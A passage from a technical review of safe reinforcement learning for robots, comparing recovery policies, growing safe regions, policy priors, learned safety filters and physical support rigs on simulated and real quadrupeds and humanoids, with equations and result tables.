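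Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, similarly point out that making a safeguard part of the environment preserves the learning algorithm's theoretical guarantees but loses information, because different unsafe actions can lead to exactly the same outcome. They studied safety filters that replace each unsafe action with the closest safe one, whereas a rescue may last for many steps. During a rescue, recording the learner's proposals probably does harm mainly by adding noise. The penalty that Yang and colleagues added instead changes the objective itself.

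### How SafeExplorer trains the learner

Daneshmand and colleagues measure how far the robot is from standing upright. For the Unitree Go1, a quadruped with 12 joints, the distance is

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(z - 0.3)^2 + \text{roll}^2 + \text{pitch}^2}$$

where $z$ is the body's height in metres and the angles are in radians. The safe region contains every state with $D(s) \le d$. At update $u$ of $N$, the radius $d$ is

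$$d = d_0 + \frac{u-1}{N}\, d_{\max}$$

The region grows on a fixed time schedule, and no condition has to be met first. On the Go1, $d_0$ is 0.05 and $d_{\max}$ is 0.15, so the radius ends at about 0.20. If the body is at the right height, the learner at first loses control when the robot tilts by more than 3 degrees, but by the end the robot can tilt by about 11 degrees before this happens.

They tested the method on two other simulated robots: the HalfCheetah, which runs in two dimensions, and the four-legged Ant. The last column of the table shows how often the recovery policy prevented a fall when it took over from the learner, in one representative run for each robot.

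| Robot | Joints | Radius, start to end | What counts as a fall | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 0.01 to 2.01 | Body more than 0.5 m above or below its normal height, or pitched by more than 90° | 99.8% |
| Ant | 8 | 0.01 to 0.41 | Body below 0.3 m or above 1.5 m | 91.3% |
| Go1 | 12 | 0.05 to 0.20 | Body below 0.22 m or above 0.65 m, or rolled or pitched by more than 60° | 97.0% |

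Each recovery policy learned to stabilise its robot from random poses before the main training, and then stayed fixed. The Ant's policy is less reliable, which Daneshmand and colleagues attribute to a penalty on large actions that kept it from making strong corrections.

During training, the two policies together earn an expected reward of $J_{\text{mix}}$. To improve it, the algorithm needs to know how a small change to the learner would affect the probability of each episode. That probability is a product of terms for the learner's actions, the recovery policy's actions and the physics. Only the first group depends on the learner's parameters $\theta$, so the others drop out of the gradient:

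$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_{t:\ D(s_t) \le d} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

$R$ is the total reward for the episode, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction of change that makes action $a_t$ more likely. The sum covers only steps inside the safe region. Daneshmand and colleagues call this a *masked* gradient because it leaves out the recovery steps. In practice they use PPO's advantage estimates instead of $R$. These estimates still reflect what happens during recovery, so if the robot leaves the region and falls, the learner's last few actions are penalized.

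An older remedy, importance sampling, keeps the recovery steps but weights each one by the ratio of its action's probability under the learner to its probability under the recovery policy. This ratio is undefined for a deterministic recovery policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. In a separate test with randomised recovery actions, Daneshmand and colleagues compared the masked gradient with importance sampling that capped the weights at 10. The masked gradient scored 1,325 on the Ant and 5,243 on the Go1, compared with 793 and 4,884 for importance sampling. The two methods scored about the same on the HalfCheetah.

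PPO also needs to predict future reward from each state, including states where the recovery policy is in control. During a rescue the learner earns no reward, so if the robot re-enters the safe region after $k$ steps, SafeExplorer sets the value of the state where the rescue began to

$$V(s_t) = \gamma^k\, V(s_{t+k})$$

A typical rescue on the Go1 lasts about 20 steps. If the state at re-entry is worth 100 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the state where the rescue began is worth 82. Rescues on the Ant average 159 steps, which would reduce the value to 20. The learner therefore has a reason to avoid long rescues even without a separate penalty. If the rescue fails, the value comes only from the reward on the final step, which is zero on the Go1. Apart from errors in the predicted value at re-entry, the formula is exact if the physics and the recovery policy are deterministic.

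Finally, an imitation term makes the learner more likely to copy the recovery policy's actions. It covers only rescues that ended back inside the safe region, because copying a failed rescue could teach the learner to fall. The term deliberately departs from the unbiased gradient. It guides the learner's actions outside the safe region, where the masked gradient provides no guidance.

### The gap between protected and unprotected performance

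Training improves $J_{\text{mix}}$, but a designer who wants to remove the recovery policy afterwards cares about $J$, the reward that the learner would earn alone. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that

$$|J - J_{\text{mix}}| \le \frac{2\, r_{\max}\, \beta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for a step, in absolute value, and $\beta$ is the discounted share of time that the learner would spend outside the safe region if it acted alone. The two policies behave identically inside the region, so any difference in reward has to come from the states outside it.

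At $\gamma = 0.99$, $(1-\gamma)^2$ is 0.0001 and the bound is $20{,}000\, r_{\max}\beta$. But a discounted return always lies between $-100\, r_{\max}$ and $100\, r_{\max}$, so no two returns can differ by more than $200\, r_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only if $\beta$ is below 0.01.

| Time outside the region, $\beta$ | Bound on the gap | Compared with the largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
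| 0.0001 | $2\, r_{\max}$ | 1% |
| 0.001 | $20\, r_{\max}$ | 10% |
| 0.01 | $200\, r_{\max}$ | 100%, so it adds nothing |
| 0.03 | $600\, r_{\max}$ | 300%, so it adds nothing |

Daneshmand and colleagues measured $\beta$ by running the finished policies without recovery. It averaged 0.00024 on the Ant, where the bound is useful, and 0.032 on the Go1, where it is not. On the HalfCheetah the final region contains every posture that does not count as a fall, so $\beta$ is zero by definition and the bound cannot be tested.

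The measured gaps between $J_{\text{mix}}$ and $J$ follow the same order. Near the end of training, the recovery policy no longer intervened on the HalfCheetah or the Ant, and the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. On the Go1, the recovery policy still controlled about 5% of steps, and the learner's return was 11% lower without it.

Removing the recovery policy from the Go1 is also unsafe. Without it, the learner fell in 39% of ten-second episodes, compared with 12% on the Ant and none on the HalfCheetah. In a related set of Go1 runs with a slightly smaller radius, the finished policy, run without recovery, had only 18% fewer falls than ordinary PPO's policy. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore treat the recovery policy as a permanent safeguard.

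The bound is tighter when the learner seldom leaves the region. A large region is harder to leave, so the bound alone would favour starting with a large one. The bound also places no limit on falls, so the case for growing the region gradually has to come from experiments.

### Falls and reward compared with other methods

Daneshmand and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds, for 8 million steps on the HalfCheetah and the Ant and 16 million on the Go1. They compared SafeExplorer with ordinary PPO, CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO, none of which had a recovery policy. They also tested two more versions of PPO, one with the recording rules of Recovery RL and one with those of Yang and colleagues. Both used the same recovery policy and growing region as SafeExplorer, so they test only how the learner uses recovery steps, not the full original methods.

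| Method | HalfCheetah falls | Go1 falls | Ant falls | Ant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 17,458 | 37,600 | 259 |
| PPO with Recovery RL's rule | 1,298 | 1,753 | 51,987 | 76 |
| PPO with the rule of Yang and colleagues | 1,135 | 5,410 | 55,202 | 70 |
| CPO | 17 | 37,364 | 838 | 1,153 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 9 | 12,859 | 3,586 | 1,530 |
| SafeExplorer | 15.3 | 830 | 866 | 2,698 |

SafeExplorer had 255 times fewer falls than PPO on the HalfCheetah, 43 times fewer on the Ant and 21 times fewer on the Go1. It also earned the most reward on the Ant and the Go1. Its reward on the Go1 was 5,509, compared with 3,808 for Recovery RL's rule at the best of the three radii tried.

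Some of the falls happened after the policy had become competent. The Ant typically fell 24 times before reaching a reward of 2,250. It reached that reward in all ten runs, while none of the other five methods did so in any run. The Go1 fell 154 times before reaching 4,500. On the HalfCheetah, only three SafeExplorer runs reached the success threshold of 4,800, compared with five for the rule of Yang and colleagues, although those five runs had more falls before reaching it.

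CPO and Lagrangian PPO assigned each fall a cost of 1 and had a limit of 0.05 per episode, or one fall in 20 episodes. Both met the limit on the HalfCheetah but earned rewards of about 2,750, compared with 3,855 for SafeExplorer. Neither met it on the other two robots.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, final cost per episode | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Lagrangian PPO, final cost per episode | 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

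On the Go1, CPO still fell in 96% of episodes at the end of training, 19 times its budget. It fell more than twice as often as unconstrained PPO and earned about a tenth as much reward. On the Ant, CPO fell as often as SafeExplorer, but its reward was not much more than the 1,000 that the Ant can earn by staying upright for a whole episode.

Daneshmand and colleagues also tried a denser cost of 1 for every step outside the final safe region. This raised Lagrangian PPO's reward on the Go1 to 4,498, but the robot still fell at least 10,000 times. The result supports using a recovery policy more than relaxation, because the constrained methods had neither. Those methods also ran with mostly default settings, so careful tuning might narrow the gap.

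### Which part of the update mattered

All versions in the next table use the same recovery policy and growing region, but they differ in how the learner uses recovery steps. Each cell lists reward first and falls second.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery steps left in the gradient | 4,884 / 165 | 1,364 / 4,505 | 6,004 / 2,844 |
| Masked gradient only | 1,982 / 306 | 222 / 50,011 | 4,374 / 972 |
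| Masked gradient and recovery value | 3,870 / 73 | 174 / 35,481 | 4,473 / 926 |
| SafeExplorer, which adds imitation | 3,855 / 15.3 | 2,698 / 866 | 5,509 / 830 |

The masked gradient alone did badly on the Ant and the HalfCheetah, so an unbiased gradient is not enough to make a recovery policy useful. The version without the masked gradient earned more reward than SafeExplorer on two robots, but it had 11 times as many falls on the HalfCheetah and 3.4 times as many on the Go1.

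Imitation made the largest difference. Runs that combined it with the masked gradient but left out the special recovery value earned 4,278 on the HalfCheetah, 2,866 on the Ant and 5,049 on the Go1, with 72, 662 and 626 falls respectively. The Ant and Go1 results are close to those of the full method. On the Ant, imitation also seems to have led the learner towards states from which the weak recovery policy could save it. Recoveries succeeded 91.3% of the time with imitation and 70.4% without it, though these figures come from one run of each.

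Whether copying only the successful rescues was essential is less certain. A version that weighted each rescue by how much the robot's prospects improved did far worse on the Ant, with a reward of 663 and 11,745 falls, but it also pushed the learner away from some recovery actions. The ablations do not include a version that simply copied every rescue.

### Growing the radius compared with keeping it constant

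To test the schedule, Daneshmand and colleagues kept the radius constant at 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of $d_{\max}$. They changed nothing else and used ten seeds for each setting. Each cell again lists reward first and falls second.

| Radius | HalfCheetah ($d_{\max}$ = 2.0) | Ant ($d_{\max}$ = 0.4) | Go1 ($d_{\max}$ = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 25% | 3,053 / 1,400 | 990 / 4 | 2,852 / 2,010 |
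| Constant, 50% | 2,272 / 3,487 | 1,322 / 8,233 | 5,409 / 390 |
| Constant, 75% | 3,154 / 5,038 | 724 / 17,854 | 5,558 / 813 |
| Constant, 100% | 3,904 / 3,746 | 469 / 25,700 | 5,817 / 1,466 |
| Growing linearly | 3,855 / 15.3 | 2,698 / 866 | 5,509 / 830 |

The Ant gives the strongest evidence for staging, because no constant radius came close to the schedule's reward of 2,698 at 866 falls. Its distance measure depends almost entirely on height, with 0.75 m as the normal value. At the smallest constant radius, the recovery policy took over whenever the body sank below 0.65 m. The Ant fell only four times but earned 990, about what it would get for staying upright, so it had probably hardly learned to move, an extreme case of conservatism. At the largest radius, the recovery policy took over only when the body had sunk to 0.35 m, 5 cm above the height that counts as a fall.

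With the schedule, the learner first practised close to its normal height and then gradually gained room to move. A constant radius between 0.1 and 0.2 might have done better than those in the table, but to match the schedule it would have needed to double the best constant reward and cut falls by about 90%.

The HalfCheetah comparison is less fair to constant limits. The smallest constant radius was 0.5, 50 times the schedule's starting value. A level HalfCheetah counts as fallen once its height is off by 0.5 m, so none of the constant radii could trigger the recovery policy before that kind of fall. At a radius of 2.0, the recovery policy never acted, so the runs amounted to ordinary PPO.

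Even so, the schedule's result suggests that early protection has a lasting benefit. Its radius passed 0.5 after about a quarter of training, yet the robot fell only about 15 times in the whole run, apparently because the learner was already stable enough to need much less protection.

On the Go1, which has the most joints of the three, a constant radius did at least as well as the schedule. At half of $d_{\max}$, the robot earned a reward of 5,409 with 390 falls, compared with 5,509 and 830 for the schedule. That is 2% less reward and less than half the falls. A constant radius of 75% of $d_{\max}$ gave almost the same result as the schedule, perhaps because that radius, 0.1125, is close to the schedule's average of 0.125. Daneshmand and colleagues conclude that on the Go1, the schedule mainly saves the designer from searching for a good constant value. This matters on a physical robot,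 where each value tried could mean hundreds of falls, but the designer still has to choose $d_{\max}$.

The distance formula may explain why half of $d_{\max}$ worked so well. A level Go1 counts as fallen when its body drops from 0.3 m to 0.22 m, a distance of 0.08. A constant radius of 0.075 triggers a rescue just before that point, while the two larger radii do not. The scheduled radius exceeds 0.08 after a fifth of training, and from then on the robot can collapse without triggering a rescue if it stays level. Giving height more weight in the distance formula might therefore have improved the schedule, but Daneshmand and colleagues did not test this on the Go1.

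They also compared four schedule shapes on the Ant. These runs used a $d_{\max}$ of 0.56 instead of 0.4, so their results are not comparable with those in the earlier tables.

| Schedule | Reward | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2,938 | 1,058 |
| Logarithmic | 3,055 | 1,120 |
| Four sudden jumps | 1,601 | 5,796 |
| Constant at $d_{\max}$ | 305 | 30,305 |

The linear and logarithmic schedules did equally well, allowing for variation between runs. Raising the radius in four jumps caused 5.5 times as many falls as raising it linearly and earned about half the reward. Each jump gives the learner control in many postures at once that it has never had to handle, whereas a smooth schedule adds them a few at a time.

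The constant radius is a weaker comparison than it looks because, at 0.56, the recovery policy would not react to a sinking body until the body was 0.19 m from the ground, and anything below 0.3 m counts as a fall. These runs were therefore almost the same as PPO without recovery, which earned 289 with 33,984 falls in the same set of experiments. The sudden jumps are a better test because they show that the path to the final radius matters as well as the radius itself.

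### The final radius, the recovery policy and the true number of falls

Daneshmand and colleagues chose $d_{\max}$ by a rule of thumb, making it large enough that the recovery policy would rarely interrupt normal movement. They did not systematically vary it under the schedule on the three main robots, but their runs at other values suggest it matters a great deal. With a $d_{\max}$ of 2.2 on the Go1, the recovery policy almost never acted, and SafeExplorer had only 1.6 times fewer falls than PPO instead of 21 times fewer.

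The exact fall counts are also uncertain. In new runs of the main settings, the HalfCheetah fell 33 times instead of 15, the Ant 423 times instead of 866 and the Go1 911 times instead of 830. A twofold difference in falls between two methods on the Ant could therefore be due to chance, but a fortyfold difference could not.

The reductions also leave out the falls that happened while the recovery policies were being trained, before the main training. During that earlier training, the HalfCheetah fell 168 times, the Ant 17,723 times and the Go1 5,469 times.

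| Robot | Reduction in falls, main training only | Reduction including recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

If 40 training runs shared one recovery policy, the falls from training it would be spread across them, and the reductions would be about 200, 29 and 18 times. A designer could also train the recovery policy in simulation, where falls are harmless, and then use it on a real robot. This would work only if the policy transferred well, and all of SafeExplorer's results come from simulation.

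Even the main training alone would be hard to do on a physical Go1. At 100 decisions a second, 16 million steps take about 44 hours, so 830 falls works out to about one every three minutes. With ordinary PPO, the robot would fall about every nine seconds.

The designer also has to supply the distance measure. It could stay simple on a robot with 29 joints, because the measure for the Go1 uses only height, roll and pitch and leaves out the 12 joint angles. But the Go1 measure also leaves out speed, whereas the thresholds of Yang and colleagues include sideways speed and roll rate.

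The original distance measure was badly scaled for a fourth robot, the two-legged Walker2D, which falls quickly. 61% of its falls happened in episodes where the recovery policy never acted, because the body could collapse before the distance reached the radius. Daneshmand and colleagues then rescaled height and tilt so that each gave a distance of about 1 at the moment of falling. They tried three final radii with the new measure, still growing the region during training.

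| Walker2D | Falls | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without recovery | 37,954 | 848 |
| SafeExplorer, $d_{\max}$ = 0.2 | 9,634 | 636 |
| SafeExplorer, $d_{\max}$ = 0.4 | 17,722 | 333 |
| SafeExplorer, $d_{\max}$ = 0.8 | 29,984 | 283 |

With the smallest region, the learner had about a quarter as many falls as PPO but earned 25% less reward. When the recovery policy was switched off, the learner's reward dropped from 636 to 260, so it had not learned to walk well alone. Relaxing the limit to enlarge the region led to more falls and less reward, although a designer would hope for more reward.

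The quality of the recovery policy mattered even more. Daneshmand and colleagues tested candidate policies on 200 states in which a walker had just begun to fall. Without intervention, nearly all of these states led to a fall within about 20 steps. The recovery policy behind the results in the table saved the robot in 97% of them. With a policy that saved it in only 72%, the robot fell 120,080 times, about three times as many as with no recovery policy, and did not learn to walk. They recommend running this test before any task training begins.

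## Expanding the safe set from a known safe policy, and training on real robots

SafeExplorer's safe region grows on a fixed timetable, whether or not the robot can handle the states it adds. Expansion can instead depend on how much the data shows about the robot. Training begins with a policy the designer knows is safe. A learned model predicts what other actions would do and estimates how wrong each prediction might be. The robot may try a new action only if the worst plausible outcome is acceptable. As data accumulates, the range of plausible outcomes narrows and more actions pass the test, even though the safety limit stays the same.

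### Checking a region point by point

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) developed an early version of this idea for robots. Their method expands the *region of attraction*, the set of states from which a policy always returns the system to a target state without leaving the set.

To verify such a region they use a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a bowl. If every step from every state with $v(x) \le c$ makes $v$ smaller, the system must slide down to the target. The exact next state is unknown, so they predict it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a margin of error to each prediction. The test at state $x$ is

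$$v(\mu(x)) + L\,\beta\,\sigma(x) < v(x) - m$$

- $\mu(x)$ is the predicted next state and $\beta\sigma(x)$ is the margin of error.
- $L$ limits how quickly $v$ can change between neighbouring states.
- $m$ is an allowance for states that lie between the points tested.

Suppose $v$ is 4.0 now, the model predicts 3.5 for the next step, and $m$ is 0.1. If the uncertainty term is 0.8, the worst case is 4.3 and the state fails the test. If more data reduces that term to 0.3, the worst case is 3.8 and the state passes. The algorithm finds the largest $c$ for which every tested state passes. It then tries the action with the most uncertain outcome among those that keep the system inside the region, updates the model and repeats.

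Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum, which has two state variables (angle and angular speed) and one motor. The first policy came from a model with too little mass and no friction, so it was safe only when the pendulum was near upright. After 50 measurements, the safe region was much larger, and the pendulum had never fallen.

The method scales badly because it tests the states on a grid. With 100 values per variable, the pendulum needs 10,000 grid points. A 29-joint robot has at least 58 state variables, so it would need at least $10^{116}$. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggested a grid that is finer only where necessary but did not try it. Some recent work on safe expansion is still tested on very small problems. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), for example, includes tests on a ground robot that moves in four directions on a flat grid.

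### Comparing a forecast with the budget

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) avoids the grid by checking actions one at a time as the robot moves. Its method, SOOPER, starts with a *policy prior*, a cautious policy that already meets the cost budget. The designer can train it in a simulator or from recorded data.

At each step the learner proposes an action $a_t$, and the robot carries it out only if

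$$C_t + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) < d$$

Here $C_t$ is the discounted cost so far in the episode and $d$ is the budget. $Q$ is a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking this action and then following the prior for the rest of the episode. If the total reaches the budget, the prior acts instead.

The forecast is pessimistic because it adds a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted cost of every future step:

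$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\, \lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\Big]$$

In practice, Wendl and colleagues train several neural networks to predict the next state and use their disagreement as $\sigma$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the disagreement counts.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has already accumulated a cost of 6. The forecasts in the table include the discount $\gamma^t$.

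| Proposed action | Forecast | Total | Which policy acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 9 | The learner |
| Second | 5 | 11 | The prior |
| Second, after more data | 3.5 | 9.5 | The learner |

With the budget fixed at 10, the first action leaves 1 unit to spare. The second might exceed the budget, so the prior takes over. Suppose the second action's forecast of 5 consisted of 2 units of predicted cost and 3 units of penalty for uncertainty. If later episodes halve the uncertainty, the forecast falls to 3.5 and the robot may take that action.

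The prior can take over safely because the learner's previous action was allowed only if the prior was expected to finish the episode within the budget afterwards. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. This limits only the average cost, and they leave guarantees about particular states, such as never being on the floor, to future work.

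The learner trains on episodes generated by the learned model, where mistakes are harmless. A simulated episode ends when the prior would take over, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. If the prior would earn 40 and the learner could safely earn 60, the learner earns more by keeping control. Without these endings, training did not discourage takeovers, and the learner continued to incur high costs on two of the test tasks.

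### Why the safe set has to grow

At the start, the learner can use only policies that meet the budget under every plausible model. This may exclude the best policy, even if it meets the budget in reality, because the learner is uncertain about the states that policy visits. A learner that only pursues reward may never collect the data needed to show that the policy meets the budget.

For example, a car might be able to reach its goal by a long detour or through a gap between obstacles. The car fits through the gap, but the model's predictions of steering at the necessary speed are too uncertain to confirm this. Repeating the detour provides little data about faster steering. Practising sharper turns in open space would provide that data but brings no extra reward, so the learner has no reason to do it and never establishes that the gap is safe.

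SOOPER encourages exploration by adding a bonus proportional to the model's uncertainty to the reward at each step. This leads the learner to choose informative actions that pass the safety check, and the resulting data enlarges the set of permitted policies. The robot works on the task from the first episode, whereas some earlier methods collected such data in a separate phase before learning the task.

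Wendl and colleagues prove that the total reward lost over $N$ episodes, compared with the best safe policy, grows at most in proportion to $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. This bound guarantees that the average loss per episode shrinks to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than roughly $N^{1/7}$, so the result is useful only when the dynamics are fairly regular.

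Both proofs also assume that small changes in state or action have small effects, that random disturbances follow a bell curve, and that the true dynamics lie within the model's margin of error. A walking robot violates the first assumption whenever a foot hits the ground. The most demanding assumption is the safe prior itself, which for a humanoid must be able to keep the robot balanced from any state in which the learner might hand over control.

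### Results from a cart-pole to a humanoid and a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with five seeds each. They trained each prior with slightly wrong physics, such as different friction or motor strength, and then continued training with the correct physics. The largest robot was the humanoid of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, with 21 action dimensions. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on every task. It also earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so.

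The humanoid result is limited evidence about preventing falls, because the cost counted joint angles outside their limits rather than falls. The prior had also trained on the walking task, so the learner was improving an existing gait.

On hardware, SOOPER trained a policy to drive a remote-controlled race car to a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions a second. Over five seeds, it roughly doubled the prior's reward and stayed within the budget throughout. It also stayed within the budget in a second experiment, which used a prior trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving. The car has only two commands, steering and throttle, and it stays upright when it stops.

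The quality of the prior affects learning as well as safety. In a navigation task with a smaller goal than the prior was trained on, learners that started from the prior succeeded, while those that started from scratch did not converge within 200 episodes. Replacing the prior with a backup controller that only braked also kept the robot within its budget, but the robot learned more slowly.

The evidence that deliberately expanding the safe set helps comes from a cart-pole task, in which a moving cart must swing a pole upright. Wendl and colleagues varied the uncertainty bonus and found that a small one left too much unexplored, while a large one wasted episodes on exploration. The bonus encourages both ordinary exploration and expansion of the safe set, so this test cannot separate their effects. Wendl and colleagues did not report the same comparison for the humanoid.

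### Dyna-SAuR: starting from data instead of a safe policy

A designer may have no safe policy to start from. Dyna-SAuR, the method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), requires only a definition of failure and recorded data. It learns a safety filter along with the policy.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Several neural networks learn to predict the robot's movements from all the data so far. Where they agree closely enough, the algorithm treats the model as certain.
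2. A filter learns, entirely inside this model, to avoid both failures and uncertain regions.
3. The policy learns the task while the filter corrects its actions.
4. The new data enlarges the certain region, so the next filter can be less strict.

The filter divides the possible commands with a flat boundary and moves any command on the wrong side to the nearest permitted one. If each command lies between −1 and 1, the permitted commands satisfy $w \cdot a \ge b$. The filter's network outputs a vector $u$ with a length between 0 and 1, which sets both parts of the boundary:

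$$w = \frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert_2}, \qquad b = (2\lVert u\rVert_2 - 1)\,\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The direction of $u$ shows which commands are safe, and its length determines how strict the filter is. With a single command, $u = 0.75$ gives $w = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, so the filter raises a command of 0.2 to 0.5. With $u = 0.25$, $b$ is −0.5 and the filter leaves 0.2 unchanged. A small penalty on the length of $u$ discourages unnecessary strictness. When Eisele and colleagues had the network output $w$ and $b$ directly, it did not learn a reliable filter.

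Dyna-SAuR was tested with ten seeds on a cart-pole and on the Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables and 6 motor commands. The Walker failed if its height left the range from 0.8 to 1.2 or its torso leaned more than 0.9 radians (about 52 degrees). Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with every alternative. On the Walker, it earned similar reward to a Lagrangian version of PPO, but less than a model-based method with no safety mechanism.

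These counts leave out the initial data, which for the Walker was 4 million steps recorded without any safety constraint. A partly trained policy kept the robot stepping and balancing while noise disturbed its commands and every other command was replaced with a random one. At the G1's rate of 50 decisions a second, that would be 22 hours of unprotected movement. The other methods received the same amount of initial data or practice, and their failures during it weren't counted either, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But as with SafeExplorer's recovery policy, the protected phase depends on an earlier phase that could damage a real robot.

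The Walker needed so much data because the filter permits a range of commands at once, and the model has to be accurate for all of them. The cart-pole, with one command, needed only 30,000 steps. If five values of each command were enough to cover its range, 6 commands would give 15,625 combinations, 12 would give 244 million and 29 would give about $2 \times 10^{20}$. A neural network can generalise between combinations, so it would not need data on all of them, but this growth is still unfavourable for humanoids.

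Expansion also worked less well on the Walker than on the cart-pole. On the cart-pole, the goal was far outside the initial certain region, so the robot could reach it only after the region grew. The reward rose with each round of training, and no run had more than one failure. On the Walker, the region grew less and the reward stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues identify expansion in high-dimensional spaces as a limitation and suggest choosing data more actively.

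The certain region can be conservative even on a small problem. In a cart-pole test, every prediction inside the region had an error below 0.01, but so did predictions in a considerably larger area outside it. The filter therefore excluded states that the model already predicted well.

### Fixed and growing limits on real quadrupeds

Researchers who train legged robots directly on hardware have mostly used simpler safeguards. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, trained Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors, under fixed tilt limits of 15 degrees in pitch and 30 degrees in roll. The constraint was that the margin

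$$f = \min(15^\circ - |\text{pitch}|,\ 30^\circ - |\text{roll}|)$$

should be at least zero on average. A Lagrangian method enforced it, so the robot could still exceed a limit and fall. In simulation, the constraint reduced falls during training from over 100 to about 40. A fixed penalty with the best weight led to even fewer, but finding that weight on a real robot would itself cost many falls.

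The real robot learned to walk forwards and backwards on flat ground in about an hour and a half. It used a hand-designed controller to stand up after falls, and alternated between the two directions to stay within its training area. Two of three runs needed no human help, and the third needed two manual resets. Training on a soft mattress and on doormats required 20 to 30 manual resets, largely because the training areas were smaller.

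Smith, Cao and Levine (2023), in *Grow Your Limits*, trained a real Unitree Go1 with 12 joints and limited how far each target joint angle could be from a standing pose. They adjusted this limit according to how predictable the robot's movements were. The limit normally rose linearly from a starting value to a final one, while a learned model predicted each next state. If the model's error exceeded a threshold, the limit dropped by 10% and began rising to the final value again, over the same number of steps as before.

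Suppose the limit grows from 0.2 to 1.0 over 10,000 steps. After 5,000 steps it is 0.6. If the robot then slips and the prediction error is too high, the limit drops to 0.54 and grows more slowly, reaching 0.77 after another 5,000 steps instead of 1.0. The limit is soft, with a penalty for exceeding it.

This rule is less cautious than SOOPER's because it tightens the limit only after a movement has produced a large prediction error, whereas SOOPER estimates the uncertainty beforehand. It is also much less demanding, since it needs no safe policy and no forecast of future costs.

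After 80,000 steps, or about 80 minutes, the Go1 reached an average speed of 0.62 m/s. An earlier system with fixed, narrow limits learned faster at first but levelled off at 0.44 m/s. In simulation, that system also stopped improving, at about 0.5 m/s, so the narrow limits probably caused the plateau. Without limits, the real robot moved too violently to collect even a small amount of data.

Smith and colleagues also tested the response to prediction errors separately, in simulation with five seeds. When the limits grew at the same constant rate but never tightened, the robot fell too often for the method to be practical on hardware. This test directly compares a schedule based only on time with one that also depends on what the model has learned, on a robot with 12 joints. Replacing the soft penalty with a hard cutoff caused even more falls.

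The robot still falls during training. Smith and colleagues consider this acceptable for a small quadruped but say it could be more serious for larger robots.

### A robot arm that supports a humanoid

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, prevented damage by holding the robot up while it learned. Four elastic ropes connected the shoulders of ToddlerBot, a humanoid 0.56 m tall with 30 degrees of freedom, to a robot arm above it. The arm followed the humanoid's horizontal movements, measured the forces on the ropes and lifted the humanoid back up after a fall. A treadmill kept the humanoid within the arm's reach.

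The schedule changes only the height of the arm, not the limits on torque, joint angle or tilt. Over 50,000 steps, the arm descends by 2 cm at a constant rate, which loosens the ropes and reduces their support to almost nothing. The ropes' support is a physical counterpart of the upward force that HoST applies in simulation, although HoST reduces its force only when the robot succeeds.

Hu and colleagues compared the descending arm with one that stayed at the top height and one that stayed at the bottom height throughout training. They tested all the policies with the arm at the bottom height and the treadmill at 0.15 m/s. The table gives averages over three seeds, and lower values mean steadier walking.

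| Arm during training | Torso roll (rad) | Torso pitch (rad) | Vertical force on the arm (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descending | 0.093 | 0.053 | 0.95 |
| Always high | 0.151 | 0.126 | 2.40 |
| Always low | 0.199 | 0.112 | 3.24 |

With the arm always high, the policy learned to depend on the ropes, and its reward collapsed when the arm was lower. With the arm always low, the robot often fell early in training, which produced poor data and slowed learning. The schedule also ends with the arm low, so comparing it with the always-low condition isolates the benefit of starting with more support on a real humanoid. But the always-low results varied widely between seeds, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

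The learning problem was also much smaller than one would expect for a robot with 30 joints. The robot had already learned to walk in simulation. During training on the real robot, the policy network stayed fixed, and the algorithm adjusted only a short list of numbers that the network takes as a description of the robot's physics. Twenty minutes of this training doubled the robot's walking speed.

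In a second task, the robot learned from scratch, in 15 minutes, to swing while hanging from the arm. It did not have to balance, and it moved only its hips, knees and ankles, with both legs making the same movements.

The arm can carry 5 kg, which is enough for the 3.4 kg ToddlerBot but far too little for the 35 kg G1. Hu and colleagues note that industrial arms can lift up to 600 kg. They propose using one of these or an overhead crane with force sensors for full-size humanoids, but they tested neither. A designer would also have to work out a new support schedule for each task, because the one for walking does not carry over to other movements.

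## Holding the bounds fixed: risk-weighted training and safety filters

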